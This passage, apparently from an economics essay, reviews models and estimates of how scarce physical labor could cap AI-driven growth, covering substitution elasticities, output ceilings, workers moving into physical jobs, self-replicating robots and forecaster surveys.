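Kording and Marinescu model an economy that needs the output of both a physical sector, which combines machines and people, and an intelligence sector, which combines AI and people. Their central idea is that intelligence "saturates". Adding AI makes physical work less wasteful, but once little waste is left, more AI adds almost nothing. If physical output stays fixed, total output levels off even as AI grows without limit.

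*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives examples of physical work that remains necessary. AI may write perfect lesson plans, but children still need a teacher in the room. New drugs still have to be tested on people, and manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build.

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that there is "no direct measurement" of σ between their two sectors. They use 0.6, a mid-range estimate for capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labor resembles intelligence. The match is loose. A bricklayer is labor but does physical work, and software is capital but does cognitive work. The manufacturing estimate may largely reflect machines replacing manual work.

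The physical sector has a weight of 0.20 in the model, close to its share of income at the model's starting values. This weight gives a ceiling of 11.2. But Kording and Marinescu chose it to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall, and it looks low for a sector that includes machines as well as people. Their highest alternative, 0.35, lowers the ceiling to 4.8. They also try values of σ from 0.5 to 0.9, which at a weight of 0.20 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 2 million. Output levels off throughout that range, but at the upper end the ceiling is too high to limit growth in practice.

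Jones finds that information technology's share of US output has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s, even as computing got cheaper. This offers some support for complementarity, because computing's share of income should have risen sharply if it easily replaced other inputs.

A fairly steady share alone would suggest a σ near 1. But computers also took over new tasks during those decades, which pushed their share up, so the underlying σ could well be lower. Either way, this history is hard to reconcile with a σ of 10.

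### The missing estimate

The table below lists the main values in use and the ceilings they imply if physical inputs earn 30% of income.

| σ | What it compares | Where it appears | Ceiling at s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Tasks in general (an assumption) | Jones and Tonetti, according to Bayesian Investor | 1.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Capital and labor | Young (2025), cited by Jones and Tonetti | 2.2 to 3.3 |
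| 0.5 | Three broad groups of occupations | Humlum (2019), behind the value in Korinek and colleagues | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | Capital and labor in US manufacturing | Kording and Marinescu | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | Occupations | Goos and colleagues (2014), cited by Kording and Marinescu | About 51,000 |
| About 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers | Meta-analysis cited by Epoch AI | None |
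| 12.9 | Remote and in-person work since 2008 | Epoch AI | None |

The estimates for occupations come closest to what is needed because they compare kinds of work rather than workers and machines. But Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and none of those they mention separates physical occupations from others. These studies also observe people changing jobs, so they share some of the problems with the estimates for skilled and unskilled workers.

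In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording calls this σ the key parameter that nobody is measuring and argues that researchers could measure it. They could, for example, track whether builders spend less on design relative to site work as AI makes design cheaper, which would suggest that σ is below 1. They would have to separate that effect from AI taking over new tasks, which can also change how a firm divides its spending.

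## How quickly the physical limit could loosen

If an economy can do twice as much physical work, with machines and materials to match, the highest output it can reach also doubles. People who lose office jobs could take up physical work, AI could direct physical workers so that they get more done, or robots could do the work instead. The first two changes would each raise physical input once, while robots could keep raising it for as long as factories could build more of them.

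### Office workers who take physical jobs

In Epoch AI's scenarios, 34% of workers do remote work, and about half of them move to physical jobs when AI takes over their work. This raises the share of workers doing physical labor from 66% to 83%, a 26% increase.

Narrower definitions of physical work allow larger gains because they initially leave more people outside it. The ceilings below assume σ is 0.5 and use each study's estimate of physical work's share of pay, except Epoch AI's estimate, which is a share of tasks.

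| What counts as physical | Share of work today | Gain if half of the others move | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people can't do remotely (Epoch AI) | 66% | 26% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Manual occupations (Kording and Marinescu) | 44% | 64% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Manual tasks (Bouquet and Sheffi) | 28.9% | 123% | 5 | 11.2 |

The last row is too optimistic because it treats most of surgeons' and teachers' work as cognitive, but AI would not free them to move into jobs such as bricklaying.

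All three rows also assume that newcomers work as well as experienced workers. A former accountant can learn to stock shelves in days but needs years to become an electrician. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites some evidence that retraining helps. A US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by about four months on average and raised later earnings by more than $18,000 in total. But a program for a third of the workforce would be far larger, and some people would stop working instead. If AI progress is rapid, the experts surveyed in the paper expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

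New workers need equipment too. Suppose labor accounts for 60% of the cost of physical production and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and machines is 0.5. If 26% more workers share the same trucks, cranes and tools, physical output rises by only about 14%.

### AI that directs physical workers

AI could also raise physical output without robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch what they do and advise them as they work. It could also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as the product of three factors:

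- **Better workers (2×).** In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average, or about one in 740, produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker.
- **Better-run firms (3×).** Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here because AI without robots can't quickly improve a firm's equipment.
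- **More workers (2×).** People move from cognitive to manual jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. They call their work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about all these gains.

The estimate is probably too high. AI advice might teach a roofer a better order of work, but it can't supply the strength, balance and practice of the best of 740 roofers. Machines also set the pace of many jobs, and truck drivers have to keep to the speed limit however good the advice they get. Some firms are more productive because they hire better workers, so multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better firms counts part of the gain twice.

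Doubling the manual workforce is the same gain as the job changes above, so the two can't be added together. The doubling is possible only if physical work is defined fairly narrowly. It would require about 41% of cognitive labor to move into physical work on Bouquet and Sheffi's figures, while on Epoch AI's figures there aren't enough remote workers to achieve it.

A more cautious estimate might multiply gains of 1.5 times from better workers, 1.7 times from better-run firms and 1.26 times from job changes, for a total of about 3.2 times. If physical inputs earn 30% of income and σ is 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to about 11 times today's output, compared with 33 times for a tenfold gain. Both results depend on machines and materials keeping up. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to end when people reach the limit of how efficiently they can work.

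### Robots that build more robots

If robots could build more robots, the workforce could grow along with output. But robot factories would need steel, electricity, chips and trucks, so the industries that supply them would have to grow too.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a whole economy could grow in this way. Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

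Physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvests only half of its output, output doubles every 20 months. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate.

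The start would be slower, because few robots exist and the machine tools to make more are scarce. In a simpler model with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

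These figures measure physical output, not GDP. The fastest-growing economy in the calculation mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories. Binder doesn't convert that economy's output into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. If childcare and live music still required people, they would take up a growing share of spending through the Baumol effect, and GDP would grow more slowly than the number of factories.

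Binder also considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. If every task takes the same amount of labor, moving everyone to the remaining tasks puts 20 times as many people on them, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time Binder expects machines to be able to do the last tasks too. The argument is weaker if more work remains. If people still had to do all of today's manual tasks, which make up 28.9% of labor input, production could grow only about 3.5-fold, even if every other worker could switch to them.

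The calculation therefore depends on AI that can run robots. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could run them, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that control has held robots back more than hardware has. But an engineer can design a hinge without being able to fit one in a cramped cupboard. Binder's examples of what robots can do today are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing all cognitive work. The yearly doubling is an estimate of how fast output could grow after AI reaches that point, and doesn't help predict when it will.

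Robot prices are already low enough that robots could plausibly loosen the physical limit. Binder writes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock at human speed. Even at 40 hours a week it would take only 25 weeks, so the robot's ability to do the job matters much more than its price.

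Robot deployment has been much slower than in Binder's scenario. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, or about 12% growth a year. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots able to build more robots could double in about a year using today's physical technology and abundant AI. Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

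If the growth rate of the number of robots doubled after every three doublings, for example, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would rise about 500-fold in a little over five years. This is only an illustration, because Davidson and Hadshar say they have no reliable data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows.

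### A slower path based on US history

Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do every task, but they expect automating the last tasks to take decades. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones estimates that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by only 19% if that labor makes up half of the economy's inputs. The ceiling formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2. Growth beyond that depends on how quickly machines take over the other half.

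To estimate how quickly machines take over tasks, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole, then judge how automated each task was in each decade. In private business, the automated share rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate that would automate half of them in about 40 years. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%, which would automate half in about 17 years.

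They then combined these rates with official data on productivity and the split of income between workers and capital. With σ at 0.3, machines in private business must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines raise output much more when firms can use them for more tasks.

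Much of the calibration depends on ChatGPT's account of what machines could do in past decades, which is a serious weakness. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's automation rate, the minimum speed advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The simulations add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. In the March 2026 draft, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. It makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them, because people still do so many other tasks during that time.

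If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May 2026, Jones presented a faster version, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor puts that in 2040. Even the most extreme scenario therefore stays below 30% growth until after 2040.

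The model doesn't separate physical tasks from cognitive ones. Its examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, caring for a confused patient with dementia and running a kindergarten class, but also negotiating a delicate business deal. If robots lag far behind other AI, an average rate of automation may overstate how quickly physical work is automated and understate the pace for cognitive work.

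### Objections to the slower path

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), a reply to an earlier draft, accepts the model as a way to study past automation but argues that little in it is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding up production. This objection applies directly to physical work. If AI made design almost free while site work stayed expensive, a machine that could lay bricks would become much more valuable, and more engineers and AI systems would work on building one.

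Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas alike, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular, and that AI may make research more productive than it was in the past. Another extension Coey suggests is adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment. They would relieve shortages of programmers or lawyers, but could do little about a shortage of plumbers unless they could operate robots or help plumbers work faster. Coey doesn't calculate how much any of these extensions would raise growth.

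Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labor around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In this view, σ matters much less once the scarce inputs are robots and energy rather than human workers, because industry can expand the supply of both. The disagreement with Jones is then almost entirely about when capable robots will arrive.

The evidence for 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth that the evaluation group METR has measured in the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Demonstrations of dexterous robots offer some support, but succeeding in a demonstration is much easier than working reliably in thousands of different buildings. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since a 2005 competition run by DARPA,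 the US military's research agency. But most of that work came before today's general-purpose AI, so its pace may be a poor guide to the next 20 years.

### Why automating 13% of tasks might be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several of the feedback loops that Coey finds missing. AI helps researchers improve software, chips and other technology, which makes AI more capable. AI also raises output, which pays for more research and more computers. But new ideas get harder to find, which slows growth. If the feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh this effect, growth keeps accelerating.

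In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues report that AI needs to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research, to bring on explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in hardware research matter most, and automating one contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

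"Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it has reached 30% a year. Just above the 13% threshold, the acceleration could take many decades. In a separate illustration where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

Both results depend on setting σ between tasks to 1, which removes the output ceiling, so the 13% figure can't show whether scarce physical work would stop growth. With σ below 1, the feedback loop would weaken as the number of AI workers grew. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks important. In that case, whether growth still explodes depends on how fast machines take over new tasks, which again makes the speed of progress in robotics crucial.

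### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. The study, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In its rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as a person.

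The median forecast for annual US growth from 2045 to 2049 in the rapid scenario is 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. The median economist gives a 10% chance that growth in this scenario will exceed 7.0%. Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at only 14%, and they expect growth of 2.5% when no scenario is assumed.

These forecasts are far below Binder's yearly doubling, even though they assume capable robots. Part of the gap comes from measuring GDP instead of physical output, but much more probably comes from different views about how quickly firms would use the robots. The survey described what AI could do, not how widely people had adopted it, and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could cause delays. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they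 expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and much less because they disagree about when it will arrive.
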